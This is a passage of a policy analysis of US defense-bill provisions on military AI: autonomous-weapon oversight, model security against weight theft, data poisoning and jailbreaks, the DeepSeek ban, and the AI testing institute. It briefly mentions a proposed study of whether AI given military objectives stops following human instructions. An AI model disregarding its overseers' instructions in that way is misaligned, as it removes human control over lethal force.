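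The department had a reasonable argument that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations, especially in the middle of a war. Anthropic's refusal was based on a judgment about engineering, which might change as the models improve. But the dispute exposed a gap in the law, because no federal statute contained the limit on autonomous weapons that had been in Anthropic's contract. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit whatever the general law of war and the department's own policies permitted.

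On June 5, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The stated aims were to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The second aim could support human control of weapons, but it could also be directed at vendors that restrict how commanders use their products.

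The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the department met it. If it did, section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act required the department to brief Congress within 30 days of the change.

The war with Iran also raised a problem with software that recommends targets to people. The military's Maven system analyzes intelligence data and evaluates possible targets. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. It also cites a Guardian article by Baker about a strike on a school. Baker argued that Maven relied on old information, because the site had stopped being part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. People had failed to update a database, Baker wrote, and "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

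Baker's account is one critic's reading of the strike. If it is right, the directive's senior review would probably not have prevented the strike, because that review covers autonomous weapons and Maven leaves the decision to a person. Military leaders must already check AI targeting suggestions independently, but Townhall, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that experts doubt the rule is easy to enforce in fast-moving combat.

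### The bills that followed

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, in March. It would prohibit the department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, and has two other prohibitions concerning lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance inside the United States. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Slotkin's office, says some command decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Her objection, unlike Anthropic's, would therefore still apply if the models became reliable enough.

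Gillibrand's June 2 bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, is similar. Besides its nuclear provisions, it would bar using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and deploying "most" fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026*. According to Gizmodo, it combines detailed design rules for weapons with a ban on some uses of AI involving nuclear weapons and mass surveillance. The bill would cover any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. For each engagement or class of engagements, the Defense Department would have to identify a commander who is accountable under military and international law, however much the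 AI contributed. The weapon would have to stay within a set period, area and group of targets, and stop if it could not. Only the commander could approve an attack on a new kind of target.

Schiff also addressed what happens when an unmanned weapon loses contact with its operators, for instance because an enemy is jamming the radio link. The weapon could then select and attack only targets, or types of targets, that an authorized person had already selected. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons. It is uncertain how Schiff's rule would affect the drones in the desert. Their commander selected a type of target but no individual radar, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was enough.

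Schiff's bill would tie AI in weapons to the Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, before Trump returned to office. The 2023 nuclear bill fixed the definition of an autonomous weapon in the department's directive in much the same way. Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo.

One weakness in the bill is that it defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could mean a general far from the fighting, who would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over attacks that a captain ordered.

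Two further proposals had the most influence on the defense bill. The Coons-Reed bill was the main source of the committee's text. According to Liang, the committee also incorporated substantial portions of a proposal from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Senate committee, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat in the House. The committee finished its work on June 10, two days after Reed and Coons introduced their bill, so Reed had probably negotiated the language with the Republican chair, Roger Wicker, beforehand.

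### What the Senate committee adopted

Judging by its section headings, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) sets its rules for autonomous weapons mainly in section 1647, on autonomous weapons policy and AI acquisition, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force.

The committee kept the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would essentially ban the use of AI to apply lethal force without such judgment. The ban would turn on the same word, "appropriate", that the directive never clearly defined. Even so, the department could no longer delete the standard in a rewrite, and the committee gave it more substance by listing what a weapon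 must have:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and its controllers must receive adequate monitoring data.
- There must be a way to intervene or to terminate the weapon's operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow people to take manual control.
- The system must keep records of its target selection data and logic.
- It must operate in compliance with international law, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement and department policy.

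Operators can easily supervise and stop an autonomous weapon while the radio link works. If the link were jammed, the operators of the desert drones could not watch or stop them, and a manual override would not help people who cannot reach the machine. The department would have to decide whether such drones should stop, return or carry on within the limits their commander set. Schiff's bill does have a rule for this case, but it is ambiguous.

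Records would help mainly after something goes wrong. An investigator could see which data led a system to a target and how old the data was. That kind of evidence would confirm or refute Baker's account of the school strike. Operators and their lawyers might also check the data more carefully if they knew someone could read the record later.

The bill would also write the two-stage senior review into law and set criteria for testing and evaluation. The department's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Enemies will look for inputs that fool the software, so a test without an adversary can make a weapon look more reliable than it is. Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. The office would then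 struggle to take on more testing, so the requirement could become a formality or delay weapons.

Another provision would set up a repository of data on weapon failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses matter because serious accidents with a new weapon may be too rare to reveal a pattern. The repository is separate from the department-wide AI incident program in the House bill.

The committee's bill also addresses the other issue in Anthropic's dispute with the department. It would ban using AI and autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law. Liang finds these protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

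The bill does not settle whether waivers would still be allowed. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the Senate text repeats the directive's standard in several places but does not directly address its waiver process. If Congress enacts the review without a waiver, the department may lose the ability to skip it in an emergency. If the deputy secretary can still grant waivers, the codified review would be easier to avoid than it appears. Both sides would benefit if the negotiators settled this in the text.

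The committee also endorsed the use of autonomous weapons and told the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, Liang reports. Section 917 concerns a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Liang describes the command as mandatory, but the Senate Armed Services Committee writes in its summary that the bill permits the department to set one up. The bill also includes a proposal by Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, for a study of whether reliance on AI erodes service members' skills. This bears on human control because an operator who has lost the skill to judge a target will probably accept the machine's recommendation.

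### The House committee's text

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee draft of May 2026, would direct the Defense Department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports or influences decisions about the use of force. The new policies would have to cover approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation (rechecking a system quickly after a change).

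The House text is firmer on one point, requiring the updated policy to preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating it. That would make it easier to assign blame after an unlawful strike, but it would not require anyone to review a target beforehand.

One clear strength of the House committee's approach is that it expressly covers software that recommends targets, such as Maven, as well as weapons that choose targets themselves. But the department would decide how strict to be, and it would have a year after enactment to issue the policy. If the bill were signed in December 2026, the policy would be due in December 2027, long after the rewrite that Trump ordered. The department could reissue the rewritten directive with whatever additions the House list required.

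### Objections from both sides

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a stricter rule than either chamber has written. In a June letter to both Armed Services Committees, the group asked Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces hold final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and cited Vice President J.D. Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Brad Carson and two other signatories wrote that, at a minimum, a person must decide on a strike and have the time and facts to think it through instead of simply accepting the machine's recommendation.

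Applied strictly, this would forbid the order to the desert drones, which the directive may allow and the Senate framework does not clearly rule out. The difference is whether a person must judge each target or may judge a whole operation in advance. A commander who has studied an empty stretch of desert may know that no civilians are there, but cannot know whether a civilian truck will drive in ten minutes later. Advocates of approval for each target have the better argument where civilians may appear. Their case is weaker for a warship facing a dozen incoming missiles, because nobody could examine each one in time.

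Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. It cited its own poll, which it describes as part of a national survey, in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. The poll is weak support for any particular text because the alternative it offered was leaving the decision entirely to machines, which neither chamber proposes. Supporters of the directive could agree with the statement as readily as critics.

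Another criticism is that the bills and the public debate focus too much on autonomous weapons. An article in Just Security argues that these weapons are only one kind of military AI that can harm civilians, and that the 2026 proposals, taken together, still leave gaps in civilian protection. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on October 22, called for strong guardrails in the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

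The opposite objection is that such rules would slow the military down. Hegseth's January memo is the department's clearest statement of that view. The military wants autonomy partly because enemies jam radio links, so a weapon that must wait for a person's approval may be useless where the department needs it most. An adversary without such rules could also attack faster than American operators can respond. Statutes are slow to amend, so a design requirement that makes sense in 2026 could block a safer design a few years later.

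These points are strongest against requiring approval for each target, which takes time during combat. They are weaker against the Senate framework, because most of what it requires, such as senior review, testing and record keeping, happens before or after an engagement. The framework could still delay the purchase of new weapons. The annual reports under the fiscal 2025 act should help establish how much the existing review has delayed them, since the reports would show how many weapons the department approved and how many received waivers. The committees could publish a summary without disclosing the weapons.

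Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise on how rigid the rules should be. Congress could codify the directive in whole or in part, keep some room for waivers, and have the rules expire after one or two years unless it renews them. That would force an early review of how the rules worked, and Congress could include a renewal in the defense bill it passes every year. But opponents could end the rules by blocking the renewal, which is easier than repealing a law.

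Even if the current negotiators drop the Senate text, it may have a better chance in the fiscal 2028 bill. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could then put the rules into his own draft of that bill, and opponents would need the votes to remove them. Coons may leave the defense appropriations subcommittee to lead the Foreign Relations Committee, so Reed might need a new partner on the subcommittee. In the meantime, the department could keep revising Directive 3000.09 and would have to give Congress only the briefings, reports and notices already required.

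## Protecting AI models and systems from theft and attack

A rule that keeps a person in charge of a weapon gives less protection if an enemy has tampered with the software that person relies on. An enemy could also steal the software to use it or study it for weaknesses. Congress has found it easier to legislate on this problem than on weapons or nuclear launch. In the fiscal 2024 act, it ordered a study and a program for finding flaws in AI models. A year later it gave the work to two standing offices, and in the fiscal 2026 act it told the Defense Department to put security requirements into its contracts with AI companies. Only the contract requirements could directly change how a private developer guards its models, and in mid-2026 the department was apparently still writing them.

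Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Attackers can also do damage without stealing the weights. They can plant false examples in the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning, or write a request that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, which is called a jailbreak.

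### The Senate amendments of 2023

On July 27, 2023, the Senate added four AI proposals to its fiscal 2024 defense bill. Their sponsors were Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The sponsors were also hosting private AI briefings for senators that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*. The proposals passed in a package of 51 amendments, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, so senators did not have to vote on them separately.

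The section numbers in the Senate bill come from Kaushik, Alexander and Titus (2023), in *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker*.

| Senate section | What it ordered | Result in the fiscal 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| 6097 | a "bug bounty" program for AI models entering military use | kept, as section 1542 |
| 6098 | a study of vulnerabilities in military AI | kept in shorter form, as section 1545 |
| 6099 | a report on data sharing within the Defense Department | apparently stripped |
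| 6096 | reports from five financial regulators on gaps in their knowledge of AI | apparently stripped |

Neither of the last two appears in the act's AI subtitle, which AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E* (2023) reproduces, or in the list of provisions in Akin's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), which also covers the rest of the act. The act could still contain a short reporting requirement that neither source includes.

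The financial report was the only one of the four proposals unrelated to defense. The Federal Reserve, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and three other regulators would have had 90 days to describe how banks use AI and what further powers the regulators needed to supervise it. The reports would have gone to the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees, and an objection from either could explain why the section was removed.

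The sponsors introduced the same four proposals as a free-standing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), on October 17, nearly three months after the Senate had passed them. This reversed the usual order, in which a bill stalls and its sponsor then tries to add it to the defense act. The bill is also useful to compare with the final law.

A bug bounty pays outside researchers to find and report flaws. Section 1542 gave the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer until June 2024 to develop one for "foundational" models, meaning general-purpose generative models that users can adapt to many tasks. But the section permits the officer to carry the program out without requiring it, and the department can adopt a model without running the program on it. The department could therefore comply by designing a bug bounty and never running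 it.

The loophole was already in the sponsors' October bill, which has the same "may" and nearly the same disclaimer, so the negotiators did not add it. The *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (AGORA, 2023), a separate bill on this subject alone, opens its section on the program in similar terms. The sponsors may have expected resistance from the department, or they may have wanted to let it decide which models were worth testing.

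Accounts differ on whether the House bill also included a bug bounty. Akin reports that both chambers' bills did, while DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program* reports that only the Senate's did. Kaushik and colleagues list none in the House committee's version, which supports DefenseScoop's account, although the House could have added one later on the floor.

Negotiators cut more from the study. In the sponsors' version, the AI officer would have had to work with the department's research agency, DARPA, and its independent testing office, and could have brought in the Energy Department, universities and companies. The final section gives the job to the Secretary of Defense and names no one to consult. It also omits a question about whether AI that supports commanders' decisions could comply with the department's ethical principles.

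Still, Congress kept the most forward-looking parts of the study. The department had to examine what happens when several AI applications interact, and whether "increased agency" in such applications makes new and unexpected behavior harder to detect. Its final report was due in December 2024, in unclassified form with a classified annex if needed.

Section 1544 of the act dealt with theft more directly than either of these. It gave the department 120 days to develop and implement a plan to protect its AI models, including large language models, and the data behind them, "in training, development, and production environments". It let the department decide what the plan would contain. Most of the section apparently came from the Senate committee's own draft, not the four senators' amendments.

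The Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, welcomed the bill's passage. In *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said he was particularly excited about the bug bounty. The Defense Department did not have to run that program, however.

### A council and a security center

The fiscal 2024 act also created a council, led by the same Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to oversee the department's use of data and AI. Section 225 of the fiscal 2025 act added to the council's duties. According to ETO, the research group that runs AGORA, the council must now assess AI models for national security risks, develop strategies to keep adversaries from gaining unauthorized access to them, and recommend laws or administrative action to Congress and federal agencies.

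This concern is broader than that of the 2023 provisions, which dealt with flaws in AI the military was using. A commercial model that the military has never bought could still help an adversary design a weapon or break into a power grid. Section 225 required a Pentagon body to consider which models could do this.

The council can only assess, plan and recommend, so it cannot order a company to protect its servers. It would also depend on developers or intelligence agencies for much of what it needs to know about unreleased models. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and better security would not keep those models from an adversary. The council could recommend limits on publishing weights, which many researchers and companies would oppose, or it could help the military prepare for opponents who have the same models.

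Section 6504, in the part of the act that deals with the intelligence agencies, set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. According to ETO's summary, the center's job is to promote secure practices and develop guidance against "counter-AI" techniques, meaning methods of attacking or manipulating AI systems.

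The NSA had already announced a center of this name in September 2023, so Congress gave a legal basis to an existing office. This has some value because a later director cannot quietly close an office that the law requires. The NSA is also well placed to give such advice, since it studies how foreign governments break into computer systems. But companies do not have to follow the center's guidance.

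### Security rules for the department and its suppliers

Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act addresses the department's own conduct in response to these threats, and section 1513 addresses its requirements for companies.

Section 1512 required the department to write a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI and machine learning systems it uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access among the risks the policy must cover. The department is to add the policy to its existing cybersecurity rules rather than build a separate system. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* says the policy must also cover staff training and security throughout a system's life.

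The policy was due by June 16, 2026, 180 days after enactment. A report on threats and the department's measures against them was due by August 31, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). AGORA labels that summary as machine-generated and unreviewed, so the August date is less certain than the June one.

Section 1513 has several steps between Congress's order and any change at a company. The department must work with industry and universities to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires. The threats and subjects it must address include:

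- insiders and other risks from the workforce
- weak points in supply chains, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- tampering by adversaries
- "unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems or data"
- security management, including continuous monitoring and the reporting of incidents
- evaluation of commercially available AI platforms

This list combines the text quoted in Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* with descriptions from Basumallik and colleagues and from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The entry on theft is broad enough to include model weights, which are the working part of the system. Physical security is on the list because a thief with access to the building may not need to break into the network.

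The framework must be "risk-based", so the department can ask more of a company that holds a powerful model than of one that supplies software for scheduling repairs. Congress told the department to build on existing standards, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's security guidelines, which many defense contractors already follow.

The department must then put the framework into its contracts. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this "an important first" and describes two routes. One is the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the department's purchasing rules, which supply standard contract clauses. The other is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks whether contractors handling sensitive data meet security standards. The requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store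 or host AI for the department, so a cloud company that runs another firm's model would also have to comply.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the department must amend the purchasing rules "or take other similar action" to apply the framework to contractors. The department could use this looser wording to move faster than a formal rule change allows, or to settle for guidance that individual contracting officers apply unevenly.

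Congress also told the department to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. A company that objects to an expensive safeguard can point to that instruction. The department would have a harder time using it to justify a framework that omitted theft or tampering, because Congress listed those subjects and the instruction concerns how much to require of contractors.

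AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) classes the section as a rule that applies mainly to the government, which is formally correct. A company has no duty under it until the department writes the terms and the company signs a contract that contains them. After that, a company that breaks the terms could lose the contract, and one that falsely claims to comply could be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a false claim.

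How well the terms protect against theft depends on which copies of a model they cover. For example, an engineer at a company that supplies the department could copy the weights of the company's newest model from a research server and sell them to a foreign government. The 2023 bug bounty would not help, because it has outside researchers look for flaws in how a model behaves, not for dishonest employees. The council set up to assess dangerous models might have flagged the model but could not have acted at the company. Section 1512 would not apply, because it covers systems the department uses and the research server is not one of them.

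Section 1513 comes closest to addressing an engineer who steals a model from the company that built it, since it covers insiders, theft and contractors that develop AI. But the company probably keeps several copies of the model, and one may run on secure servers for the military while others serve commercial customers or researchers. If the Defense Department's terms protect only the military copy, the engineer can take an identical one from a less secure place without the company breaking its contract. If the terms cover every copy, the company would need tighter security across much of its business, which would cost much more. The department will have to choose between these rules when it writes the framework, and Congress's instruction to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development gives it a reason to protect only the military copy.

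### Progress since the fiscal 2026 act

June 16, 2026, was also the deadline for the department to update the defense committees on section 1513. Basumallik and colleagues list no other date for the section, so Congress apparently set no deadline for a finished framework or for contract terms.

In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as work to monitor and advised outside experts to watch for requests for information from the department. The June update went only to the committees, so it is unclear how much progress the department had made.

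The contract stage might take years, judging by the CMMC program. The department began developing CMMC in 2019, and Mondaq's *CMMC for AI?* dates its final form to the autumn of 2025. Terms for AI could move faster because they can build on that work, but a company could still develop and replace several models before the first AI security clause appears in a contract.

Other orders press the department to move quickly. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the cost-benefit test in section 1513 with Hegseth's January 9 memo, which includes the line "speed wins", and expect the department to favor speed. Trump's June 5 memorandum then gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The department can buy quickly and maintain strong security if the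 security terms are ready in advance. Otherwise, it will have bought many models under older terms and may have to renegotiate.

Section 1533 will add standards for assessing the department's AI models. Its framework, due in June 2027, must also include security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Developers could have to follow two sets of security rules unless the department coordinates them.

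The fiscal 2027 bills do not appear to revise section 1513. Basumallik and colleagues mention provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, on the use of AI agents, and on competition among vendors. Sections 1512 and 1513 are already law, so they would remain in force even if the fiscal 2027 bill failed.

### The ban on DeepSeek

Besides protecting American models from foreign governments, Congress wanted to keep certain foreign models out of the American military. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download, and it performed nearly as well as leading American ones. Members of Congress worried that DeepSeek's app would send users' data to China and that a model built there could contain hidden flaws.

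Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act forbids the Defense Department to acquire or use certain foreign AI systems. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the section applies to AI from companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or are subject to foreign influence or control, and it names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. Contractors may not use the banned systems either. The wiki is a weak source that badly misstates the size of the whole defense bill, but Basumallik and colleagues confirm that the act bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek.

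The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case for scientific research, training, evaluation and national security work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Without a waiver, the military could not legally test a Chinese model to learn how an opponent might use it.

The ban closely resembles the No Adversarial AI Act, a standalone bill from June 2025. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, introduced it in the House with Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in the Senate. The bill would have barred executive agencies from acquiring or using AI from the same four countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A federal council on supply chain security would have published a list of the banned systems,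 and a company could have asked to be removed from the list by showing that no foreign adversary controlled the company.

Despite the resemblance, the negotiators may not have worked from that text, because members had proposed other DeepSeek bans in 2025, including one limited to government devices. Congress applied the ban to the Defense Department but not to the rest of the executive branch, apart from a narrower rule for the intelligence agencies. According to the wiki, that rule, Section 6604, requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from national security systems.

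Section 1532 does not cover the Treasury, which holds tax records, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which holds medical files, or the many civilian agencies with information about power plants, water systems and other targets for sabotage. An employee who pastes such material into a foreign chatbot could expose it just as a soldier could. Some civilian agencies, including NASA, had barred DeepSeek by internal order in early 2025, which narrows the gap in practice. But an agency head can withdraw an internal order at any time, and agencies without one have no rule.

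Dropping the published list was also a loss. Under the enacted ban, a purchasing officer can easily recognize DeepSeek's own app, but it is harder to judge an American product built on a model that its supplier downloaded from a Chinese company and modified. If the supplier runs that model on its own servers, no data needs to go to China, but any flaw hidden in the original model may remain. A central list could have settled such cases for all agencies, so that each did not have to decide separately.

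Congress could have extended the ban beyond one department and still used the defense bill. As Basumallik and colleagues recall, the fiscal 2019 defense act barred the whole government, including civilian agencies, from buying equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. A similar ban on AI would have involved the House and Senate committees that oversee government-wide purchasing, so the negotiators would have needed more people to agree.

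### Whether defense contracts can set a standard for the industry

Supporters of purchasing rules expect them to influence companies well beyond their defense work. Crowell & Moring cites the size of the department's purchasing as a reason to expect a significant effect from section 1513. Freshfields predicts that meeting the new AI security rules could become a competitive advantage, and says this has already happened elsewhere in the defense market.

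These forecasts have a plausible mechanism. A developer typically trains one model and sells it to many kinds of customers, so securing the model once may be simpler than running a strict system for the military and a loose one for everyone else. Its staff would learn the stricter practices, and its cloud providers would have to follow them. Banks and hospitals could then ask for the same protections, because the developer would already have them. Insurers and other governments could also borrow the framework.

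Purchasing rules are also easier to pass than a security law covering every AI developer, because the Armed Services Committees can write them largely on their own authority. Members who oppose regulating the industry may still accept that the military should be careful about what it buys.

The main objection is that a developer can avoid the terms by not selling to the department, even if a foreign government wants to steal its model. The department can also leave a developer uncovered by shutting it out, as it threatened to do when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

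The largest American developers have so far wanted defense work. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts also bring prestige and a route to other government customers. But $200 million is small compared with the largest developers' commercial business, and defending model weights against a determined foreign intelligence service is expensive. Stricter security terms give developers more reason to give up the contracts, or to sell the military a separate copy of a model and protect only that copy.

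Companies may be more likely to respond by running a separate copy of the model for the department, since this lets them keep the contract, and companies already run isolated computing services for government customers. If the department allows this, section 1513 will mostly protect the military's own systems, which is worthwhile but leaves commercial copies of the same weights exposed. A rule covering all copies of any model sold to the department would improve security across the industry much more, as long as the main developers kept selling to it. It would still not cover developers that do not want defense contracts, and Congress could set a minimum standard for them only through a law that applies regardless of sales.

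## The attempt to write a federal AI testing institute into law

The Commerce Department has a small office that tests AI models, whether or not their developers sell to the military. No law established the office, and it needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. In 2024 its supporters asked Congress to authorize it by the end of the year, in the defense act or another must-pass bill. Their text does not appear to have entered either chamber's defense bill. Congress still has not authorized the office, though the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 in the summer of 2026 to approve a bill that would do so.

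### An office without a statute

The office began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does little regulation. The institute was to write voluntary guidelines for companies and develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Congress gave it about $10 million for fiscal 2024, far less than a leading developer spends on training one model.

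Supporters wanted a statute mainly because a later administration could close the institute as easily as Biden's had opened it. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. A statute could also have given the institute a stronger claim to annual funding and protected the trade secrets that companies shared with it from public records requests. Several allied governments were setting up similar institutes and had reason to wonder whether the American one would outlast the election.

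In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That article dates the office's founding a year too late but correctly notes that Congress never authorized it. The center still works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The office has so far survived, contrary to its supporters' worst fear, but Lutnick was able to take "safety" out of its name and redirect its work without asking Congress.

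### The 2024 bills

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024. Her cosponsors were Todd Young, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper and Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill would have made the institute a permanent part of NIST and directed it to develop voluntary standards and tests, partly with Energy Department laboratories and allied countries. The committee approved it on July 31.

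Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), with Ted Lieu in September. It would have set up a similar center in NIST without the word "safety" in its name. The House Science Committee approved it within days, with support from both parties. The bill apparently authorized only about $10 million, roughly what the institute already had.

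Neither bill would have required companies to submit models for testing or allowed the government to stop a release. This made the bills easier to pass and may have encouraged companies to cooperate, since they risked little by letting testers in. But a developer with something to hide could decline. Supporters could reply that the government had to learn how to measure dangerous abilities before it could sensibly make any test compulsory.

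### The push at the end of 2024

On October 22, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits sent a letter asking Congress to pass a law on the institute by the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The companies had little to lose from voluntary testing, and a single federal body could spare them from answering to many testers.

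Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, was the best-known objector in the Senate. He wanted the Senate bill to scale back diversity programs. In the House, Majority Leader Steve Scalise reportedly said that summer that Republican leaders would oppose new AI agencies and regulation. The institute had no regulatory powers, but it came out of Biden's AI policy, and many Republicans saw it as a first step toward regulation.

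The sponsors had also missed the early stages of the defense bill. The House passed its version in June 2024, three months before Obernolte introduced his bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft the same month, before the Commerce Committee voted on Cantwell's proposal, and the full Senate never took up the draft. This left only the final talks, where Cruz could normally block the section as the senior Republican on a committee with jurisdiction.

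After the November election, he also expected to chair the Commerce Committee in January, which gave him another reason to wait. The negotiators published no explanation, and there is no public proof that his objection alone decided the outcome.

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which does related work, had an easier path into the same act. The Intelligence Committees write their own annual bill, which is usually included in the defense act, so the center did not need the Commerce Committee's approval.

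The Center for AI Policy welcomed the act without listing the institute among its omissions. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* instead asks for five additions in the following year's bill:

- explicit standards for testing the AI that the Defense Department buys, so that careful companies do not lose business to careless ones
- research on why AI targeting systems recommend what they do
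- recruitment of staff who can judge commercial AI without relying on the vendor
- a study of whether giving AI military objectives makes it more likely to stop following human instructions
- a wider policy of human control, covering every strategic decision to escalate a conflict

The Armed Services Committees could have written all five requests into the bill on their own authority. Congress partly met the first request with the model assessment standards in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped keep the section in the bill during the final negotiations.

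### The Romney group's plan

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a group that wanted compulsory oversight. In April 2024 he published a framework with Jack Reed, Kansas Republican Jerry Moran and Maine independent Angus King to guard against the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have had to know who their customers were, and developers would have needed government approval before releasing a covered model.

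The senators had not decided who would give that approval, and offered options including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body and a new agency. Each option involved a different set of committees. The April document was a letter asking for comments, so it contained no text for the Armed Services Committees to insert.

The group's bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), would have created a new review office in the Commerce Department. The group introduced it only in the second half of December, after negotiators had published the compromise defense text and with about two weeks left in the Congress. Romney retired when that Congress ended.

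Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee throughout 2024 and could have offered the plan for its bill, but a licensing system for civilian companies would have fallen under the Commerce Committee. The plan would also have required far more of companies than the voluntary institute did, and even the proposal to write the institute into law failed.

### New bills in 2026

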